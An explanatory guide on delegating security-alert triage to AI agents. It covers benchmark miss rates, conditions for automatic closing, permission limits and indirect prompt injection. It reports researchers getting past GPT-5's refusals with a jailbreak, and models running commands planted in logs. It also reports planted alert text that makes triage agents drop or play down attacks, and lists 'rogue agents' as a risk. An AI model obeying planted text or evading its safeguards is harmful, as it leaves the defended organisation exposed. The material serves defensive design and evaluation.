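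A team could add the missing conditions, run both versions on last month's alerts, and investigate by hand the alerts that only the looser version closes. If these all prove harmless, the team has some evidence for keeping the looser version, although they would also all be harmless in any month without a theft.

The query is predictable and the logs may be accurate, but the check can still close an alert caused by a theft, because the team has used an address to draw a conclusion about a person.

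### Asking the employee

If the records don't resolve the alert, the employee usually can. Slack automated the step of asking her years before language models could triage alerts. Slack's *Distributed Security Alerting* describes a bot that messaged an employee as soon as a monitoring system detected a sensitive action on her account. If she acknowledged the action, the bot sent a prompt to her phone, and her approval there closed the alert. If she denied it, deleted the message or didn't answer within a few minutes, the alert went to the security team. Alerts about some actions went to the team regardless of her response. Slack was doing this by May 2017, when the security company Rapid7 (2017) quoted the procedure.

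Dropbox followed Slack about a year later with Securitybot and published the code. Securitybot also required a second factor, and it alerted the security team at once if an employee denied the action. Employees added a short explanation, which the team read later in hourly or daily summaries. To avoid pestering people, the bot stopped asking for a while after someone confirmed an action, on the reasoning that three similar commands in a row probably all came from the same person. This pause is less safe for sign-ins. If the employee confirms her own sign-in from Lisbon and the pause covers her whole account, the bot won't ask about a thief's sign-in an hour later. The pause should apply only to the same device and address.

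The phone prompt is essential because an attacker who controls the account can answer messages as the employee. Microsoft warns investigators that Teams might be compromised as well as email.

A second factor isn't always a separate channel, though. *Distributed alerting with the Elastic Stack* describes Elastic's own version, in which an employee clicks "YES: This Was Me" in Slack and the workflow closes the case. The description doesn't mention a second factor or what happens if the employee doesn't reply. Its main example is an alert that someone has registered a new device for approving sign-ins. If a thief registered that device, a prompt sent to it would reach the thief. The company should use only a phone or security key that the employee registered well before the suspicious activity. A phone number from the staff records also works, unless someone signed in to the same account could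 change it.

Using several channels helps with warnings but not with confirmation. Microsoft's *What happens if there's an unusual sign-in to your account* explains that the company may message all of a customer's alternate contacts and ask for a security code from one of them. A thief who controls one contact can't stop the warning from reaching the others, but if a code from any contact is accepted, the thief can use that one to pass the check.

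The employee can also give a wrong answer in good faith. Suppose she enters her password on a fake page that passes it to the real site. She believes she has just signed in, so she will say yes to "Did you just sign in?" even though the session belongs to the thief. The message should therefore state the time, place, device and application, and for an impossible-travel alert it should list both sign-ins. A script can fill in these details from the log. If the employee answers with buttons for "all of these were me" and "at least one wasn't", no model has to interpret a reply.

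People who receive many such messages may start clicking "yes" out of habit. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Golla and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 229 people that a company could adapt. One group received a notification after signing in, while the other received one without having signed in. A company could send employees a few false notifications each quarter and measure how many confirm a sign-in that never happened. If many do, the company shouldn't let a "yes" close an alert about an unknown device.

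### When nobody replies

If the employee doesn't answer, that should count as a reason to escalate. Someone who signed in two minutes ago should be awake and near her phone, so a missing answer is more suspicious here than for most other alerts. At 3 a.m., the most likely explanation for no answer is that she is asleep, which would mean someone else signed in.

The deadline should be short, and a reminder shouldn't extend it. If the company sends 300 of these messages a month and 10% go unanswered, analysts get 30 extra cases, or about one a day. Most will involve employees who were in meetings or on planes. Undelivered messages should also escalate, and the case should note the failed delivery, since an analyst will treat a wrong phone number differently from an ignored question.

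While the alert waits for an analyst, the system can end the suspicious session and require a new sign-in with a passkey, which takes a genuine employee about a minute. Suspending the account does more harm if the alert is false, and needs its own policy.

Closing unanswered alerts after a day would keep the queue short, but it would also let a thief close an alert simply by deleting the message and waiting. If nobody is on duty at night, the company should acknowledge that no one will follow up on an unanswered question until morning, and rely on ending the session automatically.

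### Seven logins in three minutes

An agent can also raise false alarms about logins. Tsegai and colleagues give an example from ALERT-BENCH, their October 2026 test in which agents search recorded logs before deciding on an alert. A user called rebecca.blake logged in to a mail server from an address inside the network, which triggered a rule that fires on any successful login. The alert had a severity of 3 out of 15.

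The agent searched the logs and found seven successful logins to the account from that address in three minutes. It judged this too fast for a person and typical of a script, and proposed a verdict of attack with a confidence of 0.95. A second agent, which saw the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, objected that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program repeatedly reconnecting would produce the same pattern. A third agent accepted the objection and correctly closed the alert with a confidence of 0.90.

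The first verdict was wrong but had the higher confidence, so a rule that acted on any score above 0.9 would have escalated this alert. A simple query to check whether the account also logs in seven times in three minutes on ordinary days could have helped more than either score. If so, the mail program is the likely cause. The agents couldn't ask the user, and they had no access to account roles or records of planned changes, which Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding for ambiguous cases.

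The review corrected the first agent in 31 of the 1,247 investigations, each time changing a proposed escalation to a closure. In a second set of recordings, the review overturned seven proposed verdicts of attack, and the system escalated none of 124 harmless logins. This is good evidence that the review reduces false alarms about logins.

This result is not evidence that the system would catch a stolen account, because all 433 alerts of this login type in the main sample were harmless. Software that closed every one unread would have scored perfectly.

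The reasons for closing the alert would also apply to some logins with stolen passwords. A thief who has the right password doesn't produce failed logins, and one who works through an employee's infected computer has an internal address. The second agent was right that nothing in the logs pointed to an attack, but that may also be true when the password is stolen. The computer's ownership and condition, the account's later activity and the user's own answer would be more likely to show whether the login was legitimate.

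## Letting an agent close alerts

Closing alerts is the hardest part of triage to delegate, because usually no one looks at an alert again after it is wrongly closed. Delegating this task therefore requires stronger evidence that the agent is reliable than delegating the earlier ones, and much of the published evidence is weaker than its headline figures make it seem.

### A test on 1,247 alerts

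The most detailed public test is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues built from recordings by the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT). The institute set up test networks, attacked them and labelled the log entries the attacks produced. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of one recording through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised alerts on both the attack and routine activity. They sampled 1,247 of these alerts, of which 225 came from the attack.

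Each agent received one alert at a time and had to find any other information it needed. It could search for related alerts, search the logs for a user or address, count alerts over a period, look for unusual patterns and look up which computer was involved. It then had to escalate or close the alert. All the agents used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so they differed only in how they organised the work.

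| Design | How it reaches a decision | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---:|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own answer | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
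| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70%) |

The figures for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from the totals that Tsegai and colleagues report.

The simplest design missed the fewest attack alerts and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification. Self-Consistency sent the fewest alerts to analysts, only 8.5%, but missed more than half of the attack alerts. A manager who compared the five designs only on analyst workload might have chosen it.

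The five designs often missed different alerts, and 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of them. Running all five and escalating an alert whenever any of them did would have cut the miss rate to 12%. But it would also have raised the analyst load to 27%, and the team would have paid for five investigations of every alert.

### Why the agents closed attack alerts

Many of the wrong closures followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30% when at least one did. A search can come back empty because the event was harmless, or because the agent used the wrong terms or time window, such as looking for an attacker's address in the wrong hour.

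In 1,148 investigations across the five designs, the agent closed the alert without finding any records, and 211 of those closures (18.4%) were wrong. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so an alert that an agent closed after finding nothing was about as likely to come from the attack as one picked at random.

More searching didn't reliably help. ReAct escalated 87% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 12% after two empty results. The empty results may not have caused the closures, because some attacks may both leave fewer traces and be harder to recognise. However, Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar shares of attack alerts (72% and 70%) once they had found at least one record. This suggests their main difficulty was finding evidence, though they still missed more than a quarter of attack alerts after finding some.

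Asking an agent to check its own verdicts made them less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned correct closures into needless escalations, while Chain-of-Verification turned many correct escalations into closures. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine reached a different conclusion without having found any new records.

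Four of the five agent designs also made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one. Chain-of-Verification, for example, averaged 1.7 before closing and 2.6 before escalating. Agents should search more before closing an alert, since a closure usually ends the investigation.

### AIDA: a verdict, a challenge and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA, the system that handled the seven logins, to correct these faults. It splits each investigation among three model-driven agents and one ordinary program, and keeps a shared record that they can add to but not delete from.

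1. The "strategist" decides what evidence it needs and requests up to five searches.
2. The "executor", which contains no model, runs each search and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed.
3. The strategist commits to a written verdict, with the evidence for it and a confidence score. After five searches it has to decide on what it has.
4. The "adversary" sees the verdict and the evidence but not the strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that something specific is missing.
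5. The "judge" weighs the verdict against the objection, then either decides or orders another round, up to a limit of three.

The judge applies a higher standard to closing an alert than to escalating it. Escalating requires concrete evidence of an attack, while closing requires either evidence of a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify stopping, so an empty search result isn't enough by itself.

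On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven (3.1%) of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that came from the attack, and only 12 of these escalations were needless. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each investigation took about 13 seconds and cost about $0.11, so a company with 3,000 alerts a month would pay roughly $330 a month.

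AIDA also did well on a second AIT recording, in which the attackers cracked passwords, took control of a web server and stole data. It missed one of 20 attack alerts in a sample of 337. The strategist had searched for a web address that the attacker requested only once, found nothing but the original alert, and proposed closing it. The adversary and the judge agreed. With only 20 attack alerts, the result is consistent with a true miss rate between about 1% and 24%.

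### Which part of AIDA helped

Tsegai and colleagues tested what each role contributed by removing the roles in turn and running the partial versions on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack.

| Version | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
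| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The strategist alone missed as many attack alerts as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The debate reduced needless escalations, but it doesn't seem to explain the low miss rate. In the main test, too, the judge overturned only escalations, and it never triggered a second round. Most of the differences in the table are too small to be statistically reliable. The clearest difference is the harm from removing the judge and letting the adversary decide.

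Much of the improvement may have come from the strategist's instructions, which were to treat closing as the higher-stakes decision and to try other search terms or time windows after an empty result. The instructions also included a warning that the alert itself may contain the only sign of a network scan. This warning suits the test unusually well, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a web server. Tsegai and colleagues also refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. A team could give the same instructions to a single cheap agent and see how much of the benefit it gets before paying for the other two.

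Another weakness of the sample is that two of Wazuh's rules, both for web-server errors, produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and escalated no harmless ones, beating AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have known to write that script beforehand, and on a busy public website harmless errors would trigger the same rules. But a high score on this sample is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle alerts from rules that both attacks and routine work trigger, and those alerts most need judgement.

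AIDA did much worse on the five attack alerts that didn't come from web scanning. It missed all three from a scan for other network services and one of the two from an attacker gaining administrator rights. That is too few alerts to estimate a miss rate, but an intruder with administrator rights is much more urgent than someone probing a website.

Changing the model had a large effect too. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five models that anyone can download. Qwen3.5 9B, one of the two smallest, missed 4 of the 54 attack alerts, the same as GPT-4.1. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest, missed 21, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. Gemma4 31B missed none but escalated 31 harmless alerts. A published miss rate therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested.

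GPT-4.1 was about 18 months old when the test appeared, and newer models may do considerably better. There seem to be no published ALERT-BENCH results for the leading models of late 2026. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts rather than as a system that makes decisions alone.

### When the evidence comes with the alert

Other tests have produced much better scores. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called SIABench. GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts from one dataset and 34 of 35 from another. Across the two datasets, it missed 3 of the 55 attack alerts (5.5%).

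The main difference is that SIABench supplies the evidence. Each alert comes with a recording of the network traffic around it, which the researchers cut into pieces of about 10,000 packets. The agent still has to analyse the recording, but it doesn't have to work out which computer, log or hour to search, which is where many ALERT-BENCH investigations failed. The attacks include floods of traffic and repeated password guesses, which can be easy to spot in a short recording. GPT-5 is also newer than GPT-4.1, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the model.

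The same researchers set the models 25 longer investigations, each with several questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, answering an average of 82% of the questions per investigation correctly, but it got every question right in only eight investigations. A common cause of failure was an early mistake that spoiled later answers. For example, an agent that failed to extract a malicious file from the traffic couldn't analyse it.

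GPT-5 also refused some of the work as a violation of its usage policy. Jajodia and colleagues got round this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's restrictions. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but a SOC would do better to escalate any alert that its model refuses to examine.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) measured the effect of evidence more directly by giving the same four models the same alert with and without supporting evidence. The alert's only text was "Suspicious behaviour". With just that text and a summary of recent alert counts, none of the models identified the attack in any of 100 runs. When they could choose from a set of prepared searches and read the results, they identified it in 81 to 100 of 100 runs.

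The study tested a single imagined alert against one attack and one quiet half-hour, so the hundred runs measure consistency rather than performance across different attacks. GPT-5-mini, the only model that caught the attack every time, also labelled the quiet half-hour "uncertain" every time. If it did the same on other alerts, it would never close one and would save analysts very little work. The logs also came from AIT, so the study isn't a fully independent check on ALERT-BENCH.

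Some evaluations leave out the miss rate or are too small to measure it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, tested a team of specialised agents on records of real investigations, and cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% with a single agent to 14.2%. Their main results give no miss rate, only an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action. F1 combines the miss rate with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × (1 − miss rate) ÷ (precision + 1 − miss rate)

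A score of 0.78 could mean that every escalation was correct but the system missed 36% of the alerts that mattered, or that it missed none but only 64% of its escalations were correct. A team deciding whether to let the agent close alerts needs to know which is closer to the truth.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a prototype that its developers tested on six synthetic alerts. Judging by the results, four were attacks. A set of fixed rules caught three of them, and the agent caught all four. The survey concludes that such triage can reduce missed detections, but its evidence is the one extra attack that the agent caught. An agent that missed half of all attacks would still catch four out of four about once in 16 tests.

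### Miss rates from working SOCs

The best production figure comes from a system without a language model. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe a classifier used by Sophos, which monitors other companies' networks. The classifier predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, mainly from how analysts handled similar alerts over the past day, week and month. In six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with an estimated miss rate of 1.36%.

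Sophos can estimate this because it sends analysts a sample of the alerts that the classifier would have closed. The sample covers every category of alert, so common types don't crowd out rare ones. Sophos also leaves the classifier's own closures out of its training data so that it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes. In all but two cases, the event behind a missed alert also set off other alerts, so there was usually another chance to catch it.

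Sophos puts the errors at less than one wrong closure per customer per week, which still adds up to a large number across many customers. In the data that Turcotte and colleagues used to develop the classifier, analysts investigated 13% of alerts. If that share also applied to the 3.1 million, a miss rate of 1.36% would mean roughly 5,700 wrong closures in six months. Not all of these would have been attacks, since analysts also investigate alerts that turn out to be harmless.

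The closest equivalent for language models is *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), a study led by the Chinese technology company Baidu that used real alerts from an industrial SOC. The researchers had a model write triage instructions for one type of alert at a time and revise them repeatedly. They accepted only instructions that missed none of the threats in 100 past alerts. If the model couldn't produce any, alerts of that type would go to people. They then tested the accepted instructions on 150 later alerts of each type.

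| Alert type | Threats among 150 later alerts | Threats missed | Share of alerts closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing | 66 | 0% | 19% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 19% | 53% |
| Theft of stored passwords | 19 | 0% | 41% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0% | 95% |

The shares closed follow from the accuracy that Chen and colleagues report, averaged over three runs.

For suspicious programs, a model using instructions that had led to no misses on past threats missed almost a fifth of later ones. Without these instructions, the same model missed 23%, so the revision helped little. The last row contains only five threats, too few to confirm that the task is as ideal for automation as it looks. An agent with a true miss rate of 20% would catch all five about a third of the time.

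The agent failed more safely on password-theft alerts. Most of the harmless alerts in the later sample came from programs that hadn't appeared in the earlier sample, such as newly installed security software. The agent escalated about half of the alerts from these unfamiliar programs, which reduced the time saved but let no threat through. Even so, the results depend on the analysts' own decisions, which Chen and colleagues used as the correct answers.

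CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports a test on real alerts from Windows computers. General-purpose models were right about 55% to 71% of the time, while a smaller model CrowdStrike had trained for the task was right 82.6% of the time. At the confidence level CrowdStrike would use for automatic closing, the trained model could close 65% of the false positives. But the required precision at that level was 98%, so about two in every 100 alerts it closed would have been real threats. That proportion would be lower in a queue with fewer attacks.

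The research behind that account also casts doubt on confidence scores. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, found that making a model reason step by step improved its verdicts but made its confidence scores unreliable, because after reasoning they were nearly always close to 100%. They had to train a second model to read the reasoning and estimate the chance that the verdict was correct. An untrained model in that role was useless for picking out high-confidence verdicts.

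Several products use such scores to decide what to close. Elastic lets customers set the confidence threshold for its new triage agent and leaves automatic closing off by default. It suggests comparing the agent's verdicts with analysts' decisions before turning automatic closing on. A threshold of 0.95 is useful only if someone has checked that verdicts with that score are right about 95% of the time, including the verdicts on attacks.

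Newer models have made some older objections less important. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a November study that includes Google's Gemini 4, triage cost less than one cent per call and added at most about six seconds per alert. None of the answers cited an event that wasn't in the evidence. But Gemini 4's verdict on the same alert could change between runs, and attackers could get alerts closed with a plausible cover story, without planting any instructions. No one seems to have published a miss rate yet for a language-model agent that closes alerts in a live SOC.

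### Why closing everything is 99.9% accurate

An agent can agree with analysts on most alerts and still miss attacks. When attacks are rare, the worse of two systems can even have the higher agreement rate. Suppose that 10 of a company's 10,000 alerts come from attacks and that its analysts judge every alert correctly.

| | Attack alerts caught | Harmless alerts escalated | Agreement with analysts |
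|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Script that closes everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Agent that escalates 2% of harmless alerts | 9 of 10 | 200 | 98.0% |

The agent is far more useful, yet the script agrees with the analysts more often.

Rapid7 (2025) advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its triage product. This could mean that 99.93% of the alerts it closed were harmless, or that it closed 99.93% of the harmless alerts. Neither would give the miss rate. Under the first interpretation, the figure would be only slightly better than the 99.9% that the script achieves without reading anything.

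The miss rate avoids this problem because it is calculated only from attack alerts. Other measures change with the mix of alerts. AIDA needlessly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. With the same error rates in the company's queue, it would escalate about 117 harmless alerts along with nearly all of the 10 attack alerts. Its precision would fall from 95% to about 8%, or roughly 12 false alarms for each attack alert, and the analyst load from 18.4% to about 1.3%.

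A miss rate measured in one setting also may not hold in another, where attacks may be harder to recognise. An agent that catches 97% of web scans might catch a much smaller share of thefts by employees who have permission to open the files.

### The 3CX warnings

An agent's agreement with analysts is even less reassuring if the analysts are wrong. On 22 March 2023, the security product SentinelOne began flagging the desktop app from 3CX, a company that makes telephone software for businesses. Customers asked on 3CX's forum whether this was a false alarm, and some assumed it was. The app came from 3CX through the usual update and had a valid digital signature, but attackers had broken into the company and inserted malicious code before it released the update. Security researchers publicly reported the attack a week after the first warnings.

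An agent could easily have made the same mistake. It would have found a well-known supplier, a valid signature and the same program on many colleagues' computers. AIDA's judge might have accepted this as evidence of a harmless explanation. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, the revised instructions treated a valid signature and the supplier's standard folder as core evidence that a program was trustworthy. The Sophos classifier relies heavily on how analysts have handled the same kind of alert for that customer, so a few early closures would have made later ones more likely.

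All of this is usually sensible evidence, since most signed programs from known suppliers are safe. But when an attacker has compromised the supplier, it fails on every computer that installed the update. The app's behavior, such as contacting unfamiliar servers, and the sudden start of warnings on many computers would have been better evidence.

When one type of alert rises sharply, the security team should suspend automatic closing for that type until someone has found the cause. The cause is often a technical fault. Turcotte and colleagues attribute many of the spikes at Sophos to badly configured rules and failures to remove duplicates. But a malicious update can look the same in the queue as a bad rule.

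### Conditions for closing one type of alert

A team should grant the authority to close alerts one detection rule at a time, and only for a harmless cause that it already understands. "Low-severity alerts" is too broad, because it covers many rules whose attacks look quite different. An agent may reasonably close alerts of one type if all of these conditions hold:

1. Closing them takes judgement that a fixed query can't provide.
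2. The agent finds positive evidence of the harmless cause, in records that whoever set off the alert couldn't have written. An empty search, a failed lookup or a refusal by the model sends the alert to an analyst.
3. The team has measured the miss rate on known attacks of this type, with the same model, instructions and data that the agent will use, and considers it acceptable.
4. If the agent wrongly closes an alert, at least one other rule is likely to detect the attack soon afterwards.
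5. Analysts regularly investigate a random sample of the closures without seeing the agent's reasoning, and a single missed attack suspends the agent's authority.
6. The agent can't close alerts that involve administrator accounts, programs new to the company or a sudden rise in volume.

The fourth condition matters because checking a sample of closed alerts can take years to reveal a missed attack. A second rule gives the company another chance to catch the attack in the meantime.

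Suppose a rule raises an alert whenever someone creates a scheduled task, a command that a server will run automatically at a set time. Administrators create these tasks during planned updates, but attackers also use them to keep their malware running. A script first checks that a change ticket covers the server and the hour, and that someone other than the task's creator approved the ticket. The agent then reads the ticket and judges whether the planned work explains the command.

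A ticket for "new backup software" would explain a task that starts the backup program every night, so the agent could close the alert. The ticket wouldn't explain a task that downloads a script from an unfamiliar website, so that alert would go to an analyst. An attacker who knew about the planned work could still hide a malicious task among the others by giving it a convincing name, so the company would need a separate rule to detect what the task does when it runs.

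Many alert types will fail at least one of these conditions, often because the team has too few known attacks to measure a miss rate. If analysts currently read those alerts, they should keep deciding whether to close them. If nobody reads them, the agent can still escalate the ones that look suspicious and mark the rest "not reviewed by a person" instead of closing them. The company will catch some attacks it would otherwise miss, and anyone who later investigates an incident will know which alerts no analyst examined.

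## Permissions, hostile input and safe failure

Once a team has approved a task, it has to make sure the agent can do that task and little else. For example, an agent that enriches unusual-sign-in alerts and asks employees about their own sign-ins should only be able to read a few records, add a note to each alert and send a message, because any other permission adds risk and no benefit.

### Why an instruction is not a guardrail

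A guardrail works outside the model. For example, if the agent's account has no permission to change an alert's status, the SIEM will refuse a request to close the alert whatever the model writes. Writing "never close an alert" in the prompt is easier but less reliable. The model will usually obey, but it reads the instruction as text, along with the alert and the search results, and it may misread the instruction or give more weight to something else.

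OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Clinton gives the example of a company that worries about an agent deleting its production database. The company should remove the delete action from the agent's tools, but Clinton warns that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could still delete the database. The team should therefore remove both the action from the agent's tools and the permission from its account.

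### Eight limits and how to test them

| Limit | Failure it contains | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Nobody can tell the agent's actions from an analyst's | Pick ten changes from the log and name who or what made each |
| Read access to chosen sources | A misled agent exposes records it never needed | Request a payroll file with the agent's account |
| Short list of actions | The agent closes an alert or disables an account | Call each forbidden action directly, bypassing the model |
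| Short-lived credentials | A thief keeps using a stolen credential | Try an expired credential, then a valid one on the wrong system |
| Chosen outbound destinations | Data goes to an attacker's server | Connect to an unlisted site from the agent's environment |
| Rate limits | One error repeats hundreds of times | Replay 500 alerts in a test system and count the messages |
| Logs the agent can't alter | Evidence of a mistake disappears | Try to edit an entry, then compare the log with the messages sent |
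| Off switch | Harm continues after someone notices it | Switch the agent off during a task, then try its credentials |

Several of these tests use the agent's credentials without involving the model. Asking the agent to do something forbidden is a weaker test, because a refusal shows only that the model declined that time.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity in a registry, and want systems to deny access to unregistered agents. An agent running under an analyst's account would inherit her right to disable accounts, and the SIEM would record its actions as hers. Clinton considers accountability clear when a service account does a single job, or when an employee is at the keyboard and answers for what the agent does under her name. It becomes unclear when an agent uses someone's identity in systems that the person isn't watching.

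Read access can be narrower than a whole database. The agencies' example of an overly broad permission is a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings. To check whether an employee was travelling, the agent needs only that person's location on one date, so the team could build a lookup that takes a name and a date and returns a city. The lookup would also keep the agent from reading calendar entries, which someone else may have written.

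This agent can only add notes and request messages. To request a message, it supplies just an alert number and a template number, and a script fills in the rest.

A general command line should not be on the list, because it can do almost anything the account permits. *LogJack* (2026) tested eight models as cloud-debugging agents by planting commands in the logs they read. Under one of three sets of instructions, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted commands word for word in 86.2% of trials. It is an older model, but a team that gives any agent a command line relies on the model to refuse planted commands every time.

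The list can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a connection that is read-only today, and it advises blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them. It also recommends testing tools in combination, because reading sensitive data and sending messages outside the company may each seem acceptable, but together they make it possible to leak the data.

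A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires and then has to steal another, so a credential that lasts 15 minutes is safer than one that lasts a year. OpenAI also recommends restricting each credential to one task and one system. Clinton prefers to keep credentials out of the agent's environment entirely. In Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a work assistant, remote sessions run in an isolated environment, and a separate proxy adds credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them and can't leak them. However, a misled agent can still send requests through the proxy, so the proxy has to enforce the same list of actions.

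Restricting outbound traffic helps prevent data theft, because an attacker who misleads an agent still has to get the data out. For this reason, Clinton calls it the strongest control against prompt injection. In triage, though, an attacker may only want the agent to put a reassuring note on an alert, which requires no outbound traffic. Data can also leak through approved destinations. If the agent checks a suspicious web address with an outside reputation service, it sends the full address, which may contain a customer's name or a password-reset code. A script can remove everything after the domain name before the agent sends the address.

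The company sends about ten of these messages a day, so a limit of 20 an hour would be well above normal use. But an attacker could set off enough alerts to use up the limit before the alert that matters. Once the agent reaches the limit, the remaining alerts should go to an analyst, marked "employee not contacted". The agencies also recommend limits that interrupt long-running tasks, because attackers can send inputs designed to exhaust an agent's computing resources.

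The agencies describe an agent that installs updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. They advise giving agents no write access to logs. The gateway that carries out the agent's requests should therefore record them, so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account. OpenAI's minimum for such a record includes who started the task, which agent acted, what it did and to which system, any approvals and the result. Clinton notes that Cowork's activity feed includes full prompts by default. These may contain personal data, so the company should decide how long to keep them before it turns the feed on.

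OpenAI points out that switching an agent off requires both stopping its tasks and revoking its credentials. Stopping a task may leave a valid credential with another system, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Clinton recommends preparing several levels of shutdown, from blocking write actions on one connection to disconnecting everything. For this agent, the first level would stop the messages but let enrichment continue.

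### OWASP's ten agent risks

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released a list of ten agent risks in December 2025. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, according to OWASP (2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* links most of the risks to real incidents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The triage examples and limits below are illustrations and don't come from OWASP.

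| Risk | Example in triage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Text in an email changes the agent's verdict | No authority to close alerts |
| Tool misuse | The agent sends one employee 40 valid messages | Rate limit |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with an analyst's rights | Separate identity |
| Supply-chain weakness | An update adds a write action to a tool | Approved tools and versions only |
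| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a suspicious script to see what it does | No command line |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note on an old case affects new ones | Old notes count as untrusted |
| Insecure messages between agents | A forged request triggers a notification | Sender must prove its identity |
| Cascading failures | A wrong device owner leads to a wrong closure | Independent check before closing |
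| Exploited human trust | An analyst accepts a confident, false summary | Links to the original records |
| Rogue agents | The agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | Narrow permissions and an off switch |

None of the ten items on the list is specifically about ordinary mistakes, so an agent could do well in a review based on it and still miss many attacks.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights "least agency", the principle of giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. This goes further than limiting access. For example, the sign-in agent may need to read travel records, but a fixed rule can determine which alerts justify a message.

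OWASP has a separate list for language-model applications in general. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition, and excessive agency is third.

### Alerts that contain an attacker's text

Alerts quote file names, emails and web requests that outsiders can write, which exposes triage agents to indirect prompt injection. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) explains that a language model processes its instructions and outside text in the same context. Without a reliable separation between them, the model may treat the outside text as a command.

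Three studies from 2026 measured how often defences fail. Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on synthetic logs. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them adversarial. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested two Gemini models in a simulated company, with an attacker who saw each verdict and could try again.

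| Study | Model | Misled before added defences | Misled with them |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o mini | 26.6% | 11.8% |
| Karanjai and colleagues | Three production models | 83.4% | 8.4% |
| *Dynamic Reasoning* | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, up to eight attempts | 56% | 30% |
| *Dynamic Reasoning* | Gemini 4, up to four attempts | 17% | 8% |

The percentages aren't comparable across studies because the attacks and the definitions of success differ. For example, Karanjai and colleagues also count attempts to create false alarms and extract information. The Gemini percentages exclude attacks that the model closed even without tampering. This leaves 27 cases for Flash-Lite and 24 for Gemini 4, so the fall from 17% to 8% is a difference of about two cases.

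Averages can also understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. Two of the four types of planted text that Pandey and Bhujang tried hardly ever worked. An attacker would choose the other two, which succeeded about 50% of the time without defences and 24% with the strongest ones.

Summaries were more vulnerable than verdicts. Without defences, one type of planted text spoiled 96% of the summaries. None of them explicitly called the attack benign, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed them. When planted text succeeded, it usually made the model leave out the attack or play it down. This matters for the sign-in agent because analysts will read its notes before they decide. Planted text has less influence on a note that lists each fact with its source than on a paragraph the model composes freely.

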